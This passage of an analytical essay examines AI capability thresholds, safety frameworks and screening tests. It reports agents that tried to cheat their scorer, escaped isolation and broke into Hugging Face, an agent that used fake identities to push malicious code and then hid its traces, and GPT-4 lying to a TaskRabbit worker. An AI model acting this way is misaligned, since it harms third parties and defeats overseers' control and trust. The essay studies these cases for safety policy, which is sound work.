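Later evidence has made parts of Baum's assessment out of date, including his view that models could not yet carry out a hacking operation alone. OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026, and in its technical report on the incident, OpenAI advised organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction. Baum also doubted that models had instrumental subgoals, such as acquiring resources because they are useful for almost any purpose. He pointed out that a model might write about such goals only because its training data contained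 similar text. But the agents in July actually collected passwords and access that their tasks did not require.

His broader conclusion still holds. Neither of the incidents described below came close to a takeover or involved anything like the new military or surveillance technology he had in mind under technology research, one of the six characteristics.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the internet. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those were impossible. Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal service. They also got onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that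 hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. The agents were trying to cheat and already had a way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to reject answers reached by the wrong route. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

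The attack combined four of the five abilities. One agent found working Hugging Face passwords on the public internet. Others used them, along with previously unknown flaws, to take control of servers. The agents divided the work, and a single coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. They also pooled computing power that OpenAI had given them for separate tests.

Influence over people played almost no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent proposing a polite email to a dataset's owner and another rejecting the idea as social engineering, the security term for tricking people into giving access.

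The agents did influence each other, though. Some recruited agents with little budget left, pressing them to run experiments that would probably make those agents fail their own tasks. Another agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to a real company, then carried on when a second agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Persuasion may therefore matter even when no human is in the conversation.

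METR judged that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long time to work. But the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the group completed its objectives, but in a shorter account it wrote that the agents gained nothing in their test scores. Both statements can be true only if the "objectives" were to break in.

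Much of what the agents gained came from their numbers. One internal research model drove most of the attack, so many of the agents had the same abilities, and sharing results gave them more tries. If each agent has a 1% chance of completing a hard step, the chance that at least one of 700 independent agents completes it is above 99.9%, and once that agent posts the result, the others can skip the step. The true figure would be lower because copies of one model tend to fail in the same ways. The incident is good evidence that a group of agents can do more than one agent, but weaker evidence that any particular ability made the difference, because nobody compared agents with and without it.

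It is also unclear how far the case generalises. METR's team had over a thousand very long transcripts, so it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it described as often unreliable. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It ran the tests with reduced safeguards, and later found that models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. That result shows how inclined the models were to attack, but not what they could do for someone who asked them to.

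OpenAI still describes the incident as a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators uses the same phrase in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay in Planned Obsolescence, and adds that the incident might be the last warning shot.

### The 122 runs at the UK's AI Security Institute

Influence over people was central to a second incident later that month, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes in its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI was testing seven models on simulated computer networks and ran the exercise 122 times. To see the most the models could do, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against computer attacks. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations on the internet.

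AISI counted 19 such actions. Seventeen came from Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model for security work, and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 19 belonged to one continuous effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so the number of independent events is much smaller. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) also warns against using these counts to compare the models, because AISI has not established that it tested them under matching conditions.

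The Mythos agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, and used invented identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When a member of the public said the code was malicious, the agent denied it, altered the record of its earlier work and kept trying. The maintainer refused the change.

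This is the clearest case of the abilities complementing each other. The agent used its research to decide whom to approach and what to say, and it used false identities to try to get the code accepted. The code would have given it access to other computers. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute called the episode its clearest example of an agent engaging in sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to.

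The plan could not have worked, because the agent had matched a word in the exercise to the name of a public project, and neither the project nor its maintainers had any connection to AISI. Although the agent was good at gathering information, its poor judgment of what the information meant was enough to make success impossible.

But the agent could still have done harm. If the maintainer had accepted the code, people who worked on the software or downloaded it would have been compromised, and the agent would still have failed at its task. Similarly, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company, without improving their scores. The 20-step example leaves out this danger because it measures only whether the whole project succeeds. A model with four strong abilities and poor judgment may do damage because it is able to carry out a bad plan well.

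AISI accepts that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the agent wrongly believe it could not solve the task within the intended limits. In others, the agent had everything it needed but went outside the limits anyway. AISI could not determine when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

AISI and Anthropic published further findings in October. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", and that AISI had still found no evidence that it caused harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes this case from three intrusions by Claude models during tests that mistakenly allowed internet access.

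Agents in AISI's exercise also cooperated across runs, so the evidence of cooperation no longer comes only from OpenAI's models. One agent left public messages telling other agents on the same challenge how to reuse its accounts and materials, and later agents found and used them.

### Bottlenecks, defenders and single abilities

Many routes to severe harm include steps that a person must carry out physically, such as handling a dangerous material or appearing at a bank that asks to see customers in person. Baum makes a similar but milder point, that many economic tasks involve more than language, though he adds that language can accomplish a lot.

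The whole project can't succeed more often than a step of this kind does. Suppose the example has a 21st step that succeeds 10% of the time, whatever the model does. The model with five strong abilities then falls from an 82% chance of success to about 8%, and the model with one weak ability falls from 5% to about 0.5%. Having the fifth ability strong still multiplies the chance by about 15, but both models are much less dangerous than they were without the extra step.

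This objection is strongest against fears about weapons that need a laboratory. It is weak against fears about attacks on software, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face never met a physical obstacle. A model that can spend money or persuade people might hire someone to do the physical work, though each person it hires might report it.

Unlike other obstacles, human defenders can end a project at any point. If they have a 3% chance of stopping the project at each of its 20 steps, the strong model's chance of success drops from 82% to about 44%. Defenders also make retries riskier, since every extra attempt is another chance to get caught.

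The evidence from July on how well defenders do this is mixed. AISI staff ended all the runs within an hour of a security alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. A bystander and a maintainer had to stop the malicious code, and AISI said the margin was narrow in several cases because it depended on people paying attention.

OpenAI's defenders did worse. In late May, staff saw an agent using a message board. In late June, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that it did not need to be stopped. OpenAI's systems did not raise the alert that exposed the agents until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. The company says its newer monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate in hindsight.

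OpenAI's technical report also explains why combined abilities are hard to defend against. Agents can link several small weaknesses into one attack route, which defenders may miss if they assess each weakness separately.

Computer attack, as Shevlane and colleagues define it, is already a combination of abilities, because operating undetected inside a network takes planning. This is a reply to another objection, that computer attack is dangerous enough alone to make the other abilities a side issue. The Hugging Face case gives the objection some support, since the agents got in almost without influencing anybody outside their own group, but they began with passwords that they had found by searching.

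Without those skills, a model could still find flaws in software and write programs to exploit them, but it would be useful mainly to a skilled attacker, who can plan the operation and choose the target without help. Premise 2 adds little for that user, and the danger of coding alone may be enough to justify withholding the model. Premise 2 matters more for an agent acting alone and for people with bad intentions and few skills. A public release reaches many more such people than expert attackers. A developer that counts on a missing ability to keep them from doing serious harm also has to consider whether they could get that ability from a second model or an ordinary program.

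## What a capability threshold is and how one is set

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator must take a stated action. Someone has to set one before anyone can test whether a model is too capable to release. According to Premise 3, developers or regulators can set such a threshold at some level of the five abilities. AI companies have published capability thresholds since 2023, mostly for one kind of danger at a time.

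### Ability, risk and computing power

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, while a risk threshold concerns how much harm people are willing to accept. A risk threshold might be that releasing a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that risk thresholds are more principled but harder to apply, because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. They recommend that companies use a risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

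Getting from one to the other requires an estimate of how many people would misuse the model. Suppose that 1,000 people a year would attempt a certain attack, that each success would cost $10 billion, and that society will accept at most $1 billion a year in extra expected damage. If u is the amount by which the model raises each person's chance of success, then

1,000 × u × $10 billion ≤ $1 billion

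so u can be at most 0.0001, or one extra success in 10,000 attempts. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the model gives that much help. If 10,000 people would attempt the attack instead of 1,000, the limit falls to one extra success in 100,000 attempts. For attacks that have never happened, an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

Risk thresholds also take safeguards into account, so a very capable model behind an excellent filter might stay below one. Whether a model crosses a capability threshold depends on the model alone, and the filter matters only if the required action involves filtering. The argument against filtered release needs a capability threshold that requires withholding the model, and it needs a reason, in premise 4, why a better filter would not be enough.

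A third kind of threshold uses the amount of computation that went into training. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk to the public, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, unless the developer can show otherwise. A developer can estimate this figure before training starts. But it is a rough guide to ability, because better training methods produce more capable models with the same computation, and new tools can improve a finished model.

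Compute thresholds are therefore more useful for deciding which models to test than for deciding which to withhold. The October 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, used compute in this way, according to the history of earlier editions in the 2026 version. It called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which also counts gains from better methods, or after six months of improvements made after the main training.

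### The parts of a threshold

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses "tripwire" for a capability that should trigger strong and possibly burdensome precautions. A tripwire is the first half of an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay development or release until they are. This is meant to prepare developers for a danger without slowing work on models that do not yet pose it.

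A complete threshold has five parts: a threat scenario, a level of ability, a test used as a proxy for that level, a safety margin and an action. Karnofsky's proposed tripwire for persuasion is an example.

The threat scenario describes who does what harm, and how. In Karnofsky's example, AI companies forbid political persuasion, so mainly people willing to break the rules or steal the weights use models for it, which gives them an unfair advantage in elections. He looked for scenarios with a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion, even after people had responded to the new danger. Large-scale fraud might not qualify, because early cases could lead banks to improve their defences before losses grew that large.

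A scenario also has to specify the attacker. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the harmful outcome to a gate and the attacker's skills, money, equipment and access to the rungs of a ladder, with a model adding more rungs. The same model might leave a novice far from able to cause the harm but enable a well-equipped laboratory to do so. A score for the model alone therefore cannot show how close anyone is to causing harm.

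A model reaches the level of ability in the persuasion tripwire if it can produce a "dramatic" rise in the number of people who change their minds, or take some action, per dollar spent. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of a conversation but not its cost, so their persuasion experiments do not settle whether models have reached this level. A real campaign would also have to pay for voters' attention, which could easily cost more than the model.

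Nobody can safely run the whole scenario, so developers need a substitute test. Karnofsky proposes designing each tripwire around a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that somebody could in principle run within about a year. For persuasion, an expert would build a campaign around the model, and researchers would randomly assign volunteers to that campaign or a traditional one, then compare the cost per changed vote. A model that did well might still lack the dangerous ability, but no harder practical test would be available to show this, and Karnofsky thinks the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has it. Easier tests can still rule the danger out, since a model that fails at something the limit eval requires would fail the limit eval too.

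Whether a model crosses a capability threshold can depend on whether the test measures written plans or laboratory results. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 people, access to models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to how many completed the work.

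A safety margin is the gap between the capability level at which a developer acts and the level it considers dangerous. It allows for errors in the test, for users who get more out of a model than the testers did, and for improvements before the next test. Suppose danger begins at 8 on a ten-point scale, test scores may be one point too low, and new tools could add half a point before the next test. The developer should then act at a score of 6.5.

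Anthropic once required a sixfold buffer between its current models and a threshold. It dropped the fixed number in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise one. That doubt is reasonable, but without a fixed number, outsiders have no simple way to check whether a company has left any margin.

A developer can respond to a crossed threshold without restricting the model. If a model crossed Karnofsky's persuasion tripwire, the developer would first study how it persuades people and whether it favours some views over others. The developer might then impose strict limits, or might let everyone use the model for persuasion so that rule-breakers no longer have an advantage.

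### One limit per ability, or one for all five

The claim about release concerns all five abilities together, while most published thresholds each cover one kind of danger. The same model can therefore be judged too capable to release by one standard but not by the other.

Suppose testers score a model from 0 to 10 on each of five abilities. Under a single-limit rule, the developer withholds the model if any score is above 8. Under a joint rule, it withholds the model if the geometric mean of the scores (the fifth root of their product) is above 6.

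| Model | Scores | Single-limit rule (no score above 8) | Joint rule (geometric mean no higher than 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-rounder | 7 on all five | Highest score 7: release | Mean 7.0: withhold |
| Coding specialist | 9 in coding, 2 on the other four | Highest score 9: withhold | Mean about 2.7: release |

The specialist's geometric mean is (9 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2)^(1/5), or about 2.7, compared with an ordinary average of 3.4. The geometric mean is lower because weak scores pull it down more, much as one weak ability greatly reduced the chance of completing the 20-step project described earlier.

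A joint rule therefore makes sense when a project needs every ability and nobody else can supply the missing ones, as with an agent working alone or a user with few skills. It makes less sense for the skilled attacker described earlier, who may need help only with coding. The specialist is the more dangerous model for that attacker, yet the joint rule allows its release. The rule would also allow the release of a model that scored 10 on four abilities and 0 on the fifth, because its geometric mean would be zero, even if an ordinary program could supply the fifth ability.

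The joint rule also depends on where testers set the zero of their scale. The all-rounder has a geometric mean of 7.0, while a model that scores 9 on four abilities and 3 on the fifth has a mean of about 7.2, so the uneven model ranks as more dangerous. If the testers had set the zero two points higher, every score would be two points lower, and the means would be 5.0 and about 4.7. The ranking would reverse although neither model had changed. A single limit avoids this problem because the testers can lower it from 8 to 6 to match, and every verdict stays the same.

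Setting the joint limit at 6 would also need a justification. One way is to treat each score as a chance of success, so that 7 means 70% on each step. The all-rounder would then complete the 20-step project about once in 1,250 attempts, and a model with 6 on all five would complete it about once in 27,000. Whether either figure is acceptable depends on how many people would try, how much damage they would do, and whether a test score approximates a chance of success at all.

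There is very little data that could answer these questions. There is no long record of AI-assisted catastrophes to compare with models' scores. Controlled tests could fill part of the gap, but there are many combinations of abilities to test. Five abilities with just three levels each give 3^5, or 243, combinations, compared with 15 results when researchers study each ability separately. Researchers also have few frontier models to compare, and a new model is often better than the last at several things at once, so it is hard to tell which combination caused a change.

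The single-limit rule is therefore better supported for now, at least for coding, where evidence from cyberattacks shows that one strong ability can give a skilled user most of what they need. But staying under five separate limits does not prove that a model is safe. Chin draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which parts that each seem to work as intended still cause a disaster by interacting. A developer that applied both rules would withhold both models in the table, but also a larger number of harmless ones. The single-limit rule with an adequate safety margin would do much the same here, since a developer that acted at 6.5 would also withhold the all-rounder.

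Another approach is to skip the formula and set a threshold for a whole project, as Karnofsky does in one of his two tripwires for cyberattack. A model would cross it if it could raise a moderately resourced state's remote hacking operations to the level of the best intelligence services, which takes planning and research as well as code. His other tripwire covers only finding and exploiting software flaws. He says this ability alone does not clearly pose a major risk, partly because defenders would use it too.

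With a project threshold, nobody has to decide how to weigh persuasion scores against coding scores. But the threshold covers only the projects someone thought to include, and more realistic projects are harder to test safely.

### What the published frameworks cover

The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. One covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and another covers the development of new ones. The third covers AI systems that might sabotage the institutions relying on them, and the fourth covers AI that automates or greatly speeds up research. Cyberattacks and persuasion have no thresholds of their own. Anthropic says it deals with risks outside this policy in other ways, including its rules for users and its research on social effects.

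Of Anthropic's thresholds, the one for sabotage comes closest to a joint rule on capability and access. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Moderate capacity is enough because a system with that much access needs less skill to do harm. A model could therefore cross the threshold when a company gives it more access, even if its test scores stay the same.

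The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set thresholds for biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. It removed persuasion, which OpenAI had previously rated alongside other catastrophic risks. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

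OpenAI's general criteria help explain that decision. Among other things, it reserved thresholds for harm that is severe and either sudden or irreversible. Political persuasion usually works slowly, and in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the effect on opinions was gone within months. The argument is weaker for persuasion aimed at a few people in important positions. Karnofsky warns that an AI system outside human control might persuade a company's own employees to bypass its security, which could take only one conversation.

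By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches this threshold if people could misuse it to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm. As Chin notes, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The others are cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

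The table shows where each of the five abilities comes in.

| Ability | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | EU Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Through sabotage and automated research | Long-range autonomy under study, no threshold | Through misalignment | Through loss of control |
| Coding | Through automated research | Computer attack, AI self-improvement | Computer attack, AI research | Cyber offence |
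| Finding information | Through weapons expertise | Through weapons expertise | Through weapons expertise | Through weapons expertise |
| Influencing people | Only as deception by AI systems | No threshold since 2025 | Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation |
| Using resources | No separate threshold | Self-replication under study, no threshold | No separate threshold | Through loss of control |

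None of the four sets a limit on all five abilities together, so a developer could follow its framework closely without ever deciding whether a model with all five is too capable to release. The Code comes closest. According to Chin, one of the features used to identify further systemic risks under the Code is whether their effects compound or cascade. All three companies also have thresholds for AI research, which is not among the five abilities.

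A model that crosses a threshold usually needs stronger safeguards, and the developer withholds it only if they fall short. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. Before Google DeepMind releases a model that has reached one of its thresholds, it reviews whether safeguards have reduced the risk enough. Developers who sign the EU Code agree to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and if it is not, one option is to keep the model off the market.

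Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations become much stricter as models improve. At its threshold for known weapons, a developer should show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, either by using the product or by stealing the weights. At the threshold for automated research, the developer should show the same for any user, including teams backed by the most powerful states. If no filter can meet that standard, a framework built around safeguards has the same practical effect as a ban on public release.

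### Vague thresholds and broken pledges

Critics often object that companies write thresholds too vaguely to bind anyone, or loosen them when a model gets close. Karnofsky criticised the vagueness in 2024. At the time, OpenAI's framework referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" and Google's to "significantly enabling" a non-expert, and people could disagree about whether a test result met either description.

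Exact tests have problems too. When Anthropic stopped tying its thresholds to predefined tests in October 2024, it said such tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required. It now asks mainly for a strong argument that a model is safe, and admits that people may have very different ideas of what makes an argument strong.

Anthropic has also changed the content of its rules several times. In 2024 it downgraded a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently from a threshold to a "checkpoint" that leads to further tests. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied its ASL-3 security standard to a model, it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the standard had to withstand. Anthropic argued that the dangers came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable,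 but the timing of the change invites suspicion.

The largest change was to Anthropic's commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the first edition of the policy, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed the company to deploy a model beyond a threshold only with the required safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with company plans, stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and promises to delay that depend on its competitors.

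In its current policy, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations. In the first, it has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It would then delay until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or no longer had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it would delay until it matched their level of protection. Neither promise applies if some competitors are close behind and one of them is careless, which is likely in a competitive industry. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other cases.

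Anthropic argues in its defence that no single developer controls the total risk. If it stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. It says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI's 2025 framework already had a similar exception, which allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

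The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was not persuaded, and wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the main change was that Anthropic no longer committed to withholding potentially unsafe models if someone else had released one first. His follow-up post added that the company had broken promises that many people relied on for important decisions. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and is married to its president, replied to this kind of criticism in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier editions had warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He also acknowledged that people could easily have concluded that the company had bound itself.

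Karnofsky is right about the wording, but his reply concedes much of the objection. If a company can withdraw a pledge when competition makes it hard to keep, the pledge gives little protection in the very situation people wanted it for. A conditional promise could still work if several companies made compatible ones and could check each other's safeguards, because each would then have a reason to wait for the others. Without that check, each can assume that another is being careless and go ahead.

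Later in the year, Anthropic reached its threshold for automated research, which tested the new rules. One way to meet the threshold is to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Anthropic defines a doubling as two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. For instance, if computing power and training methods each normally improve threefold in a year, ordinary progress is ninefold a year and doubled progress is 81-fold.

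Anthropic narrowed this definition in July 2026. Steady or slowing progress no longer counts, even if it would be far slower without AI. The company said that the threshold should mark the start of rapid self-improvement and had been hard to define precisely. In its August risk report, it put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article on the company's filings, reports that METR read the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures, which leaves almost no margin below the limit of 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view.

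On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale. It based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, since a developer may expect faster progress before any one model demonstrates it. But Zinner points out that outsiders cannot check the decision, because Anthropic has not published enough of the forecasts behind it.

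This is evidence against the idea that companies always move a threshold to avoid crossing it. Anthropic announced the crossing while preparing to sell shares to the public, when it had good reason to avoid alarming investors. But a company can more easily admit crossing a threshold when it doesn't have to withdraw a model or stop building new ones, and the announcement committed Anthropic to neither. At this threshold, the company plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, do ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour systematically, get better at finding jailbreaks, and publish its findings for outside review.

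Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. Since February, Anthropic has promised much less in its policy about what it is willing to do alone, so more now depends on what developers are required to do.

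## Testing whether a model has crossed a threshold

Premise 3 also includes the claim that developers or regulators can test whether a model has crossed the threshold they set. Most company policies rely on such tests, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. If the tests miss a model that has crossed the threshold, the policy fails even when the company follows it exactly.

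### The 2023 test of GPT-4

The first screen of this kind took place before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI gave early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR. The team tested whether the model could gain resources, copy itself and avoid shutdown. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview about the work, Beth Barnes said she wanted someone to check whether future systems were safe before companies built them, and certainly before those systems had internet access.

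ARC placed GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. The researchers then examined whether this program, on a rented server with a little money and a language model API account, could earn more money, set up more copies and make itself more robust. They tested parts of the problem as separate tasks, which included tricking a particular person into giving up a password, installing an open-source language model on a new server, making a sensible plan that identified the program's own vulnerabilities, hiding its traces, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

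GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself, gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, though it managed some of the necessary steps. Barnes wrote at the time that models had some success at browsing the internet, getting people to do things for them and making long-term plans, though not yet reliably.

The test became famous for the conversation Baum cites, in which the model asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, an anti-robot puzzle, and then falsely denied being a robot. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows that the model did less of this alone than the short version suggests. The instructions told the model to hire someone to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service, and supplied a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250. ARC had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher did the typing and clicking. When the new account's login page showed another CAPTCHA, the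 model proposed giving it to a copy of itself, and the researcher replaced that idea with a hint that the worker could solve it.

GPT-4 came up with the lie itself. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. The worker solved the puzzle, and the agent left a five-star review and a 10% tip, but the puzzle had expired by the time the agent went back to enter the answer. The episode is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 could get through a login page, although it is good evidence that the model could produce a convenient lie.

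ARC also admitted larger limits. It could not fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of examples). It also never tested the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. ARC said that reliably judging the released model would require both steps. Barnes called the testing "insufficient for many reasons".

The team ran a stricter test later that year, in which researchers no longer helped an agent that got stuck. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, named the ability "autonomous replication and adaptation", which covers acquiring resources, making copies and coping with new obstacles. ARC Evals built four agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and set them 12 tasks, from finding information in a file to retraining an open model. The agents completed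 only the easiest tasks. One agent that had to obtain a student's university password researched a different person with the same name and made an unconvincing login page. It then kept clicking the wrong part of a web host's site, so the page never went online.

ARC Evals concluded only that casual users of these models were unlikely to be able to create dangerous autonomous agents. It did not claim to have found the upper limit of what the models could do.

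### A screening procedure, step by step

Today's screening tests add several steps to ARC's. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a model that can guide an unskilled person through a complete break-in at a small company.

The developer begins with quick, automatically graded tests, such as questions about security and short exercises with known software flaws. If the model lacks a skill that a break-in requires, the developer can stop testing. ARC Evals chose its 12 tasks on this principle, so that an agent that could not complete almost all of them was unlikely to be able to replicate itself. A model that passes may still be harmless, because it may lack something the tests didn't cover.

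If a model passes, the developer tests it on harder tasks that resemble the whole project, such as taking over a simulated company network. Success counts as evidence that the danger is real. The simulation might be easier than a real network, since it may have no security staff, but the developer now has to explain why that difference is enough to keep people safe.

A model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks a capability unless the testers have tried hard to make it succeed. This effort, called elicitation, includes switching off refusals, writing better instructions, building better tools around the model, giving it more time and attempts, and fine-tuning it on similar work. Testers need elicitation at every earlier step too, because a model that fails the early tests with poor tools might pass them with good ones.

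The next step is to run trials with human users, which measure how much the model adds to what people can already do. Researchers randomly assign some people to work with the model and others to work without it. These trials need many people. If 5% of unaided people would succeed and the model doubles that to 10%, a trial with 75 people in each group would detect the difference only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 430 people in each group. The laboratory trial of 153 people described earlier may have been too small to find an effect of this size if few people in either group completed the work.

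Outside testers then repeat some of the work, because a developer has an interest in finding its own model safe. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it the finished model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR understood this review to be a check for confidential information, and says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public facts, so METR warns readers against treating the evaluation as robust oversight.

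Finally, someone has to judge whether the model has crossed the threshold, allowing a margin for error. This judgement can take the form of a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. A safety case requires the developer to explain why the tests are good enough, instead of merely reporting that the model failed the tasks in them.

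METR's published conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol supports a weaker claim about AI self-improvement than the one OpenAI made. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats the model as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but says it does not reach "High" in AI self-improvement. METR concluded that the model did not reach "Critical" in self-improvement, the level above, which leaves open whether it reached "High".

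### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails every one of n independent trials. Its true chance of success, p, might still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When the number of trials, n, is more than about 20, the bound is close to 3/n. The last column of the table shows how many successes to expect in 10,000 attempts after release if the true rate equals the bound.

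| Trials, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Successes in 10,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | About 3,900 |
| 30 | About 10% | About 950 |
| 300 | About 1% | About 100 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | About 1 |

METR normally runs each of its software tasks six times. The bound is a worst case, which is what matters for a severe harm, even though a model that failed 30 times may well never succeed. In the earlier example of a billion-dollar limit on extra damage from cyberattacks, the model could add no more than one success in 10,000 attempts. Supporting that figure by this method would take about 30,000 trials without a success for a single kind of attack. If each trial took an agent a day and cost $100, the developer would need $3 million and several thousand agents running at once to finish within a week.

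The trials also have to be independent, and they rarely are. If testers run 30 tasks ten times each, and the model always gets the same result on the same task, the 300 trials provide no more information than 30 would, and the bound goes back to about 10%. Attempts after release aren't independent either, because once one user finds a method that works, others can copy it.

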